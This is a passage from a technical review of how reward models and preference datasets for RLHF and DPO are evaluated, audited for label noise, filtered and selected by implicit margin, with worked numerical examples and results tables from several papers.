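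Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, replaced people with a gold reward model, which let them run many more comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the same data, each with a different share of the labels flipped. Every model took a turn as the gold standard while the other nine served as proxies. For each combination they computed

(score after training on the proxy − starting score) / (score after training on the gold model − starting score),

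with all the scores coming from the gold model. If training on the gold model raises the score by 10 points and training on the proxy raises it by 6, the ratio is 0.6.

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. The correlations may be lower for human preferences, because the ten models shared a base model and differed only in randomly flipped labels, whereas a real reward model may differ from people systematically, for example by overrating long answers.

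Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy predicted PPO results best when the chosen responses came from near the top of the gold model's ranking and the rejected ones from the middle. For best-of-N, pairs from the middle and the bottom worked better. A likely reason is that PPO moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, so the order among good answers matters more. Testing with more responses per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same annotation budget.

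The larger experiments in RewardBench 2 confirmed the difference between the two uses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each question from seven benchmarks, mostly in maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. A model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of its choices. Most of these benchmarks have correct answers, so the correlation shows that the score predicts how well a reward model finds correct answers, but it is much weaker evidence that the score predicts whether people would like the responses the model chooses.

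Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy began with an average benchmark score of 54.1, and a comparable model trained with DPO reached 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the DPO level, so beyond a moderate score, RewardBench 2 no longer distinguished between them. Some high-scoring reward models barely helped or made the results much worse. This happened when the reward model had been trained from a different language model than the policy, or on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a good reward model instead of using the finished model.

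Accuracy can be just as misleading when researchers use a reward model to rank language models. Li and colleagues used both of their reward models to score answers from 18 language models, then compared the resulting rankings with the public Arena leaderboard. On expert questions outside coding and maths, the two reward models' accuracy differed by only 6 points (71.5% and 65.5%), but the correlation between their rankings and the leaderboard was 0.87 for LM Arena's model and 0.25 for the public one.

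The kind of error probably explains this. If people choose language model X over Y in 55% of comparisons, a reward model that contradicts them at random in 30% of cases still favours X in 52%, which is detectable with enough prompts. If a reward model makes just as many errors but enough of them fall on comparisons that X should win, it will rank Y first, and more prompts will make the wrong ranking look more certain. Accuracy alone does not distinguish between these two reward models.

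### Pairs on which reward models differ most

Two decent reward models agree on most pairs, so labelling those pairs reveals little about which model is better. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore collect judgments only on the pairs where two models differ most.

They took 1,000 prompts, generated five responses to each, and had ten reward models score them all. Since every reward model has its own scale, they rescaled each one's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and a pair of responses, the discrepancy is

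| (A's score for response 1 − A's score for response 2) − (B's score for response 1 − B's score for response 2) |.

If reward model A scores two responses 0.9 and 0.2 while model B scores them 0.3 and 0.6, the discrepancy is |0.7 − (−0.3)| = 1.0. For each of the 45 possible matches between two reward models, Luo and colleagues kept the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancies. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response in each pair was better, which took 450 judgments instead of the 10,000 needed to judge every pair. As a check, three researchers in language processing labelled 200 of the selected pairs, and Claude agreed with their majority 94.5% of the time.

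Seven of the ten reward models also appear among the top scorers on RewardBench 2, and their order changes sharply:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Agreement with Claude on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 37.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 91.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 26.0% |
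| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 44.1% |

The model with the highest score on RewardBench 2 finished last of the ten. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate how robust some reward models are.

The percentages show how a model compares with these particular opponents, and adding a strong competitor would lower everyone else's. The average over all ten reward models is 49.9%, as one would expect if the two models in a match nearly always favoured different responses, so that one was right and the other wrong. A model with 25% agreement is therefore not necessarily wrong on three quarters of ordinary pairs.

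The rescaling may also have influenced the ranking. It depends on the highest and lowest scores each reward model gave to any response, so a single extreme score shrinks the margins between all of that model's other scores. When such a model is compared with one whose scores are widely spread, the largest discrepancies will mostly be pairs on which its preference is weak and the other model's is strong. Repeating the selection with ranks instead of rescaled scores would show how much this matters. The result is still a good reason not to rely on one benchmark when choosing a reward model, but it is weaker evidence about which model to choose.

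### Style, length and values

A reward model might score one style higher, such as formal answers, whatever the user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests for this with 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the most suitable of the four. In one set about armed robbery, a terse, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

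A reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would be right on exactly 50% of pairs and pick the best of four 25% of the time, because each response is the right one for one of the prompts. The highest accuracies among the 24 systems Zhou and Li tested were 70% on pairs and 49% on choosing among four. The prompts state the desired style explicitly, so human disagreement does not obviously explain why these scores aren't higher.

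Wording also had a large influence. Each prompt came in three versions with the same meaning, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate system on pairs, ranked the four responses identically for all three versions in only 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that ranked all four responses at once, was almost as accurate on pairs but gave identical rankings in 16% of cases. If paraphrasing a prompt can reorder the responses, part of any margin reflects how the user phrased the request. However, language models wrote the prompts and responses, and Zhou and Li point out that the systems might rank differently on text from real users.

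The Skywork model that came seventh of ten in the discrepancy competition came first on this test, so its low rank in the competition does not show a general weakness.

Length is harder to isolate, because longer answers often also differ in content. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a reward model scores a short, correct answer about mitochondria at 1.23 and a longer, incorrect one at −0.92. These scores alone don't show whether the model penalised the mistake or the length.

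In 2024 Frick and colleagues included a naive baseline that scored responses on verbosity. On programming problems it picked the correct solution in only 31% of pairs. Two real reward models also did worse than guessing, at 44% and 49%, possibly because they preferred longer code. Luo and colleagues later found the opposite error in their case studies, where some reward models favoured a shorter answer to a question that called for more depth. In one case, the question was what happens if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers corrected the myth of mass suicide, but the reward model scored the shorter one higher and Claude preferred the fuller one. Readers could reasonably agree with either. With only five cases, it is also hard to separate a reward model's bias towards brevity from a judge model's bias towards detail.

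Huo and colleagues trained a small classifier to read properties of a response, such as whether it is verbose or harmful, from the internal state that a reward model turns into a score. The classifier's accuracy on verbosity did not exceed 82.2% for any of the 16 reward models in their main comparison, and it was exactly 82.2% for three quite different ones. The same pattern would appear if the classifier gave the same answer every time and that answer was correct for 82.2% of the test responses, so the result is weak evidence that reward models encode length. Even higher accuracy would show only that the information is available, and a reward model may not use it in its score.

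The results on harmfulness vary more. The classifier reached 91% with one reward model based on Llama 3.1, compared with 80% for the Llama 3.1 chat model. With another reward model, UltraRM-13B, it reached 54.5%, compared with 78% for a Llama 2 chat model of the same size. Training on preferences can apparently make a model more sensitive to harm or leave it with very little sensitivity. Two reward models could therefore agree on which answers are helpful but disagree on which are acceptable.

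The benchmarks are less informative about contested values. Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided safety prompts on which users may disagree about what a model should do. Zhou and Li used only harmless prompts in their safety category and list cultural context and the user's background among the influences they did not cover. A reward model could therefore do well on both benchmarks and still consistently favour one side of a political or moral question.

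## Checking a dataset's labels with an independent reward model

A reward model that predicts only two thirds or three quarters of people's choices can still help find wrong labels, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the labels. To check a dataset, a researcher computes the explicit margin of every pair and reports the agreement rate, which is the share of margins that are positive. Researchers often then filter the dataset, usually by dropping pairs with a negative margin.

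Suppose four pairs have margins of 2.1, 0.3, −0.1 and −3.0. The agreement rate is 50%. The last two pairs lower it equally, although the third is nearly a tie and the fourth strongly contradicts its label. Researchers therefore also report how the margins are distributed.

### Five open datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran this check on five open datasets that developers use for DPO.

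| Dataset | Size | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | A mixture of earlier datasets, including UltraFeedback |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | A mixture of open datasets, with a minimum reward for chosen responses |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | Scores from GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Human ratings |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | Working code against a version with inserted bugs |

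The scores came from FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the first four datasets, the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on Code-Preference-Pairs, possibly because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly worse explanation. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that many pairs in these datasets are in the wrong order.

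Ties also explain some of the disagreement. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 often gave both responses the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary. Any reward model will agree with about half of the labels on these pairs. If a fifth of all pairs are tied, an overall agreement rate of 75% means about 81% agreement on the rest.

In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Djuhera and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs by comparing mean scores. If the mean covers all five ratings, longer responses have an advantage. A concise answer with ratings of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 has a mean of 2.8, while a longer, less accurate one with ratings of 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3 has a mean of 3.2 and becomes the chosen response. A reward model that scores the concise answer higher contradicts this label even though the annotators made no mistake.

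FsfairX is also not fully independent of the data. Its developers trained it on UltraFeedback, among other datasets, and TuluDPO overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback. Training on a dataset's labels teaches a model to reproduce them, including the wrong ones. FsfairX therefore probably agrees with UltraFeedback's labels more often than a reward model trained on other data would.

The distribution of margins also differs between datasets. In TuluDPO, ORPO and UltraFeedback, the margins spread widely, with many large positive values. In HelpSteer2, they cluster around zero, so small errors in the reward model could change the sign of many of them. Code-Preference-Pairs has some large margins and many small ones, which come mainly from pairs where both programs do the same thing and the chosen one only adds comments.

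As a check on FsfairX, Djuhera and colleagues scored TuluDPO and ORPO again with a reward model from the Skywork family. The margins had a similar distribution, but with more large values in both directions. The two reward models could still contradict different labels. If each contradicts 25% of them, the histograms could look the same whether the two sets of pairs are identical or have nothing in common. The number of pairs that both models contradict would be more informative.

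### How many flagged labels are wrong

Suppose that a reward model identifies the better response in 75% of pairs, that 10% of the labels are wrong, and that the two kinds of error are independent. "Better" here means the response that most people would choose. The reward model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70.

The check flags the remaining 30% of pairs. In 7.5% of all pairs the reward model is right and the label is wrong, and in 22.5% the label is right and the reward model is wrong. So only a quarter of the flagged pairs are mislabelled, and treating the disagreement rate as the share of wrong labels would overestimate that share threefold.

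Dropping the flagged pairs still improves the labels in this example. It removes three quarters of the wrong labels and lowers the error rate from 10% to 3.6%, but three quarters of the discarded pairs had correct labels. Reversing the flagged labels instead would raise the error rate to 25%, because every label would then match the reward model, which is wrong that often.

We cannot work out how many labels are wrong from the agreement rate alone. If the reward model's errors are independent of the labelling errors, 75% agreement could mean that the model is 75% accurate and no labels are wrong, that it is 85% accurate and 14% of labels are wrong, or that it is 95% accurate and 22% of labels are wrong. The share of flagged pairs that are mislabelled is 0% in the first case, 49% in the second and 84% in the third. The accuracies measured on Arena votes are mostly between 57% and 75%, so the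 third case is unlikely for open-ended prompts.

The annotators' and the reward model's errors are often not independent. If both favour confident wording, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the check will miss them. The next table keeps the reward model's accuracy at 75% and the share of wrong labels at 10%, and varies only how often both are wrong about the same pair.

| Pairs on which both are wrong | Agreement rate | Flagged pairs that are mislabelled |
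|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (independent errors) | 70% | 25% |
| 5% | 75% | 20% |
| 8% | 81% | 11% |
| 10% | 85% | 0% |

The agreement rate rises as the check becomes less useful. In the last row, the reward model repeats every labelling mistake, so all the flags are false alarms. If the reward model and the labels were never wrong on the same pair, agreement would be 65% and 29% of the flagged pairs would be mislabelled. At these error rates, most flags are false alarms no matter how much the errors overlap.

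The size of the margin helps to identify the more suspicious labels. Suppose the reward model is well calibrated, so that before anyone looks at the label, a margin of m means a probability of σ(m) that the chosen response is better. If 10% of labels are wrong independently of this, the odds that a given label is wrong are

(0.10 / 0.90) × e^(−m).

The probability of a wrong label is 23% at a margin of −1, 45% at −2 and 86% at −4. It exceeds 50% only when the margin is below −2.2. A filter that drops every pair with a negative margin will therefore discard many labels that are probably correct, especially in a dataset like HelpSteer2, where most margins are small.

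A second reward model also helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. When two models with 75% accuracy both contradict a label, the probability that the label is wrong is 50%, up from 25% with one model. With three, it is 75%. Reward models trained on overlapping data share some of their errors, so the probability will rise less.

### Filtering by reward and the UltraMix dataset

Djuhera and colleagues used their scores to build a new training set, UltraMix, from the five datasets. They also had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rate the quality and difficulty of each prompt and assign it to a type of task. They then selected the data in five steps:

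1. Keep pairs with a positive margin, a prompt of good or excellent quality, and a difficulty above "very easy".
2. Within each dataset, keep pairs whose chosen response scores above the 25th percentile, or above the 80th for Code-Preference-Pairs.
3. Remove duplicate prompts, which leaves 170,000 pairs.
4. Add 17,000 maths and coding pairs with positive margins.
5. Add 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high-scoring chosen responses but prompts of only average quality.

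The result has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and 81% of them come from TuluDPO.

The second step compares scores across prompts, although a reward model's training comparisons do not support this. Djuhera and colleagues found that both chosen and rejected responses scored higher on harder and better-written prompts. The percentile cutoff may therefore select for certain kinds of prompts more than for well-labelled pairs.

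Two instruction-tuned models were trained on the data with DPO to test it. The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO, positive margins only | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Mixture, filtered only by margin | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Mixture, filtered only by prompt quality | 53.29 | 58.18 |
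| UltraMix recipe without the margin filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix after step 3 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| Final UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final UltraMix beat TuluDPO by 2.1 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen. Six other models also did better with it, by 1.1 to 1.9 points.

The margin filter helped but was not sufficient. Removing it from the full recipe lowered both models' scores by more than three points, but using it alone on the mixture gave the lowest scores of any filter, below unfiltered TuluDPO. It worked better within single datasets, where dropping pairs with negative margins raised the average by 0.5 to 1.5 points for all five datasets and both models. The balance of tasks may explain the difference. Filtering one dataset by margin leaves most of its composition intact, whereas results from a mixture of five depend on how much of each dataset it contains. On the MATH benchmark,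 Llama scored 13.8 with the mixture filtered only by margin, compared with 22.7 with TuluDPO.

Removing the contradicted pairs from TuluDPO did at least as well as the first three UltraMix steps combined. UltraMix moved clearly ahead only after the additions in steps 4 and 5. Djuhera and colleagues made these additions after seeing that the 170,000-pair version lagged behind TuluDPO on coding and instruction following, and they tested the result on the same benchmarks. Part of the improvement may come from tuning the data to those benchmarks. The results on six additional models make it less likely that the gain is specific to Llama and Qwen, but they come from the same benchmarks.

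The last step's improvement is also hard to credit to the 3,000 pairs. TuluDPO's reported share of the dataset rose from 76% to 81% in that step, an increase of about 12,000 pairs, so more of the dataset seems to have changed than the description suggests.

Djuhera and colleagues also tested a stricter filter on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest margins lowered the reported average by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen, whereas dropping only the pairs with negative margins raised it by 0.7 and 0.4. The stricter filter leaves less data, which may explain some of the gap. A similar comparison on the original five datasets is hard to use because one variant's scores match those of the 170,000-pair UltraMix on every benchmark.

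The 14 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and compliance with instructions that a program can check, and none measures what people prefer. The results are good evidence that dropping contradicted pairs can improve training data for such tasks, but they do not show that people would like the trained models' answers better, or that the discarded labels misrepresented anyone's preference. Someone may sincerely prefer the friendlier of two explanations of a maths problem, even if the other is more rigorous. Removing that pair could raise a maths score while making the dataset less representative of what people want.

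Filtering also passes on the reward model's biases. Suppose annotators chose the shorter response in 40% of pairs, and a reward model that favours length contradicts 40% of those labels but only 15% of the others. The agreement rate is 75%, and filtering reduces the share of pairs in which the shorter response was chosen from 40% to 32%. The filtered dataset has an agreement rate of 100% by construction, so checking it again with the same reward model would not reveal the shift.

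### A much lower estimate of label noise

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 3.58% of the labels in HelpSteer are noisy. This does not contradict the 20–30% disagreement on HelpSteer2, because the paper used a different method and a different dataset, the earlier HelpSteer, which has about 37,000 rated responses.

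The 3.58% is the share of examples flagged by Cleanlab, a tool for finding mislabelled data, and not by the optimal-transport method in the paper's title. Cleanlab takes a classifier's predictions for examples the classifier wasn't trained on and, roughly, flags those where the classifier is unusually confident in a label other than the recorded one.

Elsewhere in the paper, Pan and colleagues treat each response separately and count it as good if its helpfulness rating is above the dataset's mean. If they did the same here, a Cleanlab flag means that one response's rating looks too high or too low, not that a pair is in the wrong order. Suppose two responses deserve ratings of 4 and 3 but an annotator swaps them. If the mean is below 3, both responses count as good before and after the swap, so there is no error for Cleanlab to find, even though the preference pair built from these ratings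 is in the wrong order.

Scoring responses separately would also explain two very high estimates in the same paper, 38.97% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 47.77% for SHP, a dataset of human preferences. The paper counts 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, so each response is probably one sample, labeled "chosen" or "rejected". But these labels only record which response in a pair was preferred, so a good response can be labeled "rejected" and a poor one "chosen". A classifier without information about the other response will contradict many correct labels.

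Both papers examine UltraFeedback. Cleanlab puts its label error rate at an estimated 6.09%, while FsfairX's scores contradict 20–30% of its labels. Pan and colleagues treat the UltraFeedback and HelpSteer labels as reliable enough to serve as the truth in their experiments, whereas Djuhera and colleagues treat a fifth or more of the UltraFeedback pairs as errors to remove.

Pan and colleagues then flip some of the training labels and test whether their method, SelectiveRM, can learn despite them. SelectiveRM matches the recorded labels to the reward model's predictions using optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to match two distributions with the smallest total distance. The distance for each match is the difference in meaning between the two responses plus the difference between the recorded label and the predicted score. Training only has to match a fixed share of the data,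 so the method can leave out labels that do not fit the predictions for similar responses.

On HelpSteer, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error on unaltered test labels from 0.083 to 0.063. It worked best when the share of data it had to match was close to the share of correct labels. Pan and colleagues knew that share because they had added the noise themselves. A researcher using real data would have to estimate it, and the published figures for UltraFeedback range from 6% to 30%.

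### Reversing labels instead of removing pairs

Reversing a wrong label gives a correct pair, whereas dropping the pair wastes the comparison. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the HH-RLHF data and averaged the ten explicit margins of each pair, which they called its preference strength. Preference strength was negative for about a quarter of the pairs. Training on the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made a reward model worse, but reversing their labels made them useful.

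Averaging cancels errors that differ between the ten models. But all ten were trained on the labels they were used to check, so a mistake that annotators made consistently would look like a strong preference.

Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) added human verification to the curation of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of which were used for training. People verified the labels of a much smaller set, language models labelled more pairs using these as guidance, and reward models helped screen the rest. With verified labels, one can measure how often a reward model's flags are right. If a quarter of all flagged pairs are mislabelled, checking 200 of them by hand estimates that share to within about six percentage points.

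Some label noise may not need correcting, depending on how the data will be used. In another paper from 2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin reversed increasing shares of the labels in public datasets and found that reward models tolerated a good deal of this noise. The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why. If 88% of people prefer a response and 30% of the labels are then reversed at random, that response still wins

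0.88 × 0.70 + 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.65,

or 65% of the comparisons. The fitted margin shrinks from 2 to about 0.6 but keeps its sign, so with enough data the reward model still ranks the responses correctly.

Language models trained directly on preference pairs seem to tolerate label noise less well. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) reversed 30% of the training labels, trained models on them with six methods designed for noisy preferences, and compared each with ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. Four of the six methods won only 27–39% of the comparisons. The paper's own method, also called PLC-DPO, won 62%, and ROPO, which combines filtering with a noise-aware loss, won 57%. The comparisons used a small set of prompts, with a reward model as the judge.

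PLC-DPO looks for wrong labels during training, using the implicit margin of the policy instead of a separate reward model. It subtracts the recent average margin from each pair's margin and divides by the recent standard deviation, which gives a standardised margin z. It then divides a total weight of 1 among three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the pair is a tie. In the simplest setting, the three weights are proportional to

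e^z, e^(−z) and e^(−|z|).

The training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a loss that pushes the margin towards zero. At z = 2 their weights are 96%, 2% and 2%, and at z = −2 the reversed-label loss gets the 96%. PLC-DPO starts with ordinary DPO, because the margins are uninformative at first, and later applies the correction more strongly where one weight is clearly much larger than the others.

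Because the margin is standardised, reversal can get the largest weight even when the policy favours the chosen response. For example, if the margins have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −0.5, and reversal gets a weight of 58%. The weights are therefore a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the reversal weight averaged 27% when Cho and colleagues had reversed 5% of the labels, and 47% when they had reversed 30%. They warn against reading the weights as an audit of the dataset.

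The weights do contain some information about individual labels. With 20% of labels reversed, a reversed pair had a higher reversal weight than an untouched one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Cho and colleagues also tested whether the tie weight reflects disagreement among people, using MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgments per pair. The weight averaged 0.081 for pairs on which annotators were unanimous, 0.090 where they disagreed and 0.100 where most called a tie. This is the expected order, but the differences are probably too small to identify individual contested pairs.

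## Selecting preference pairs by the model's own implicit margin

The implicit margin of a pair, unlike the explicit margin, depends on the policy, so it can show whether a particular model already separates the pair. Researchers use it to decide which pairs to label or train on, but they disagree about whether to keep pairs with small margins or large ones.

### Computing the margin

The calculation needs the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model, which means running each model once over each response. Suppose β is 0.1 and the four results are:

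| Response | Policy | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (100 tokens) | −118 | −130 | 12 |
| Rejected (80 tokens) | −84 | −88 | 4 |

The implicit margin is 0.1 × (12 − 4) = 0.8, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 69% probability that the chosen response is preferred. The policy is still far more likely to write the rejected response word for word (log-probability −84, against −118 for the chosen response), partly because the rejected response is shorter. The margin measures only how training has shifted the two probabilities.

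The sign of the margin shows whether the policy ranks the two responses in the same order as the label, and the absolute value shows how strongly the policy favours one over the other. Swapping the labels changes only the sign, so the absolute margin can be computed before anyone labels the pair. A "small margin" can mean either a small absolute value or a low signed value. Among margins of 0.8, −0.1 and −3, the smallest in absolute value is −0.1, but the smallest signed margin is −3. Huang and colleagues show a wrongly labelled pair with a signed margin of −5.5. Selecting the smallest signed margins would pick this pair early, while selecting the smallest absolute margins would probably leave it out.

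### Zero margins before training

DPO usually starts with identical copies of one model as the policy and the reference. Every log-ratio is then log 1 = 0, so every pair has a margin of zero and the margins cannot rank the data when a developer wants to select it.

One solution is to compute the margins with a model already trained on preferences, but this requires some labelled data and an extra round of training. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reduces both by training a small model on a small random sample and using it to score the rest of the data. On UltraFeedback, the margins from Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were strongly correlated, which suggests that a small model can replace a larger one from the same family. Both sets of margins correlated only weakly with a reward model's explicit margins.

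The other solution is to drop the reference model and use the length-normalised log-probability, β log π(y|x) / |y|, where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the implicit reward in SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO. It gives non-zero margins even for an untrained policy, but it measures how probable a response is under the policy, not how much training has changed that probability. In the example, the reference model's average log-probability per token is −1.30 for the chosen response and −1.10 for the rejected one, so the rejected response has the higher reward. After training, the averages are −1.18 and −1.05, so the rejected response still has the higher reward even though training raised the chosen response's probability more.

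Huang and colleagues note that SimPO's reward is a length-normalised version of DPO's with a uniform reference model, which gives every token the same probability. Such a reference cannot correct for how predictable a text was to begin with. A stock apology can score higher than an unusual but better answer because it is easier to predict. A small margin means that the two responses are about equally predictable, whether or not the policy has learned to prefer one of them.

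### Choosing which pairs to label

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of selecting pairs with small implicit margins in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, to make good use of a limited labelling budget. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples to get a reference model, then trained it further with DPO to get a policy with non-zero margins. The policy generated eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt.

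Yang and colleagues selected pairs in two ways. Within each prompt, they took the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest, or the first two responses. Across prompts, they started with one random pair per prompt and kept those with the smallest or largest margins in the whole collection. Because none of the pairs had labels yet, they could compare only absolute margins.

PairRM, a reward model that compares two responses directly, then labelled the selected pairs in place of human annotators. It also judged the resulting policies by comparing their answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of 805 instructions. Because a policy might learn to exploit PairRM's quirks, GPT-4 also judged the answers.

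Small-margin pairs gave better results than random pairs, which gave better results than large-margin pairs, both within and across prompts. The large-margin pairs seem to have been harmful, not just uninformative. When Yang and colleagues added pairs in order of increasing margin, performance dropped as the last 5,000 came in, and when they added them in the opposite order, it rose at the end. Over three rounds of generating, labelling and training, policies trained on small-margin pairs kept improving, while those trained on random pairs eventually got worse.

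The implicit reward agreed with PairRM's ranking on only 55% of the small-margin pairs within prompts and 54% across them, compared with 63% and 61% of the large-margin pairs. The policy ranked the pairs that helped it most barely better than chance, which fits the idea that they contained something it had not yet learned.

But the experiment does not test one of the method's main risks, which is that human annotators would probably disagree more often on close pairs. It treated PairRM's preferences as the truth, so no label could be wrong and even near-ties got consistent labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs are harder to label and that they did not include this in their costs.

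### The gradient argument

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, apply the idea to datasets that already have labels. They argue that pairs with small margins teach a model more because they have a stronger influence on training. In DPO, the size of the update from a pair with implicit margin m is proportional to

σ(−m),

multiplied by how sensitive the margin is to the model's parameters. The factor σ(−m) is 0.50 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes it.

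The factor continues to rise below zero, to 0.88 at −2 and 0.98 at −4. Qi and colleagues leave negative margins out of their argument because these indicate that the model has the preference backwards. However, their method keeps the pairs with the lowest signed margins, so it selects strongly negative ones first. If the scoring model contradicts more than 10% of the labels, a 10% selection contains only pairs that it ranks backwards. That much disagreement is likely, since Yang and colleagues' policy contradicted PairRM on 37% of the pairs for which it had the strongest preference within each prompt.

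The argument also concerns the model that computes the margins, but Qi and colleagues train a different model. At the first step, this new policy is a copy of its reference model, so every pair has a margin of zero and σ(−m) is 0.50. A large update is also not necessarily useful, because some of the largest updates come from wrong labels that contradict a firm and correct preference of the model.

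By the same formula, pairs with large margins that the policy ranks correctly contribute almost nothing to training, so most of the change must come from the 37% or so that it ranks backwards. Training on large absolute margins may therefore have done badly for Yang and colleagues because it forced the policy to reverse many firm preferences at once. They suspected instead that the policy overfit to pairs on which it was already confident.

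### Results with a tenth of the data

Qi and colleagues computed the margins with a publicly available Llama 3 model trained with DPO and its checkpoint from before that training. They kept 10% of each of four datasets, one of human preferences (SHP) and three synthetic. They then trained reward models based on Gemma 2 2B and, separately, Llama 3.1 8B policies with DPO. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and the policies' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge.

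| Dataset | Pairs | Reward model: selected / random / all | DPO policy: selected / random / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 70.6 / 68.8 / 70.1 | 17.9 / 16.6 / 17.8 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 75.9 / 71.9 / 78.1 | 20.6 / 19.6 / 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 73.3 / 70.2 / 73.9 | 18.4 / 17.5 / 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 75.2 / 73.9 / 75.6 | 19.9 / 18.6 / 18.7 |

The selected tenth beat a random tenth every time. For the policies, the difference is about one percentage point, which is less than the standard error of a single win rate on 805 prompts, but it is in the same direction on all four datasets. Compared with the full dataset, the selected pairs gave a less accurate reward model in three cases out of four. Including the scores for individual RewardBench categories, the selected pairs won 11 of 20 comparisons, or 55%, although the paper's text gives over 67.5%. They did better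 for the policies, but on Skywork a random tenth also beat the full dataset, so part of the gain there came from using fewer pairs.

On Skywork, scoring the pairs, selecting a tenth of them and training the policy took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on all the pairs. Scoring with two other pairs of models gave nearly the same reward-model accuracy. The selected responses were somewhat longer than average, but choosing the longest tenth gave an accuracy of only 73.0%. Dividing the implicit rewards by length did not help, as Yang and colleagues had also found.

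Two results suggest that many of the pairs with the lowest margins are badly labeled. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, where answers can be checked, training on the selected pairs gave lower accuracy than training on random pairs for three of the four datasets, with the widest gap on RLHFlow (69.9% against 75.6%). When Qi and colleagues kept only the lowest 5% of SHP, overall accuracy fell from 70.6% to 62.8%. A shortage of data does not obviously explain this drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the tenth of UltraFeedback that gave 73.3%. A random 5% of SHP would be a useful comparison.

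### When difficult pairs harm training

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They split a dataset in half, train a model on each half with DPO, and use each model to score the half it has not seen. They repeat this with three random splits and average the results. They measure difficulty by the DPO loss on the unseen pair, −log σ(m). This loss falls as the signed margin m rises, so the pairs they consider too difficult are the ones that Qi and colleagues select first.

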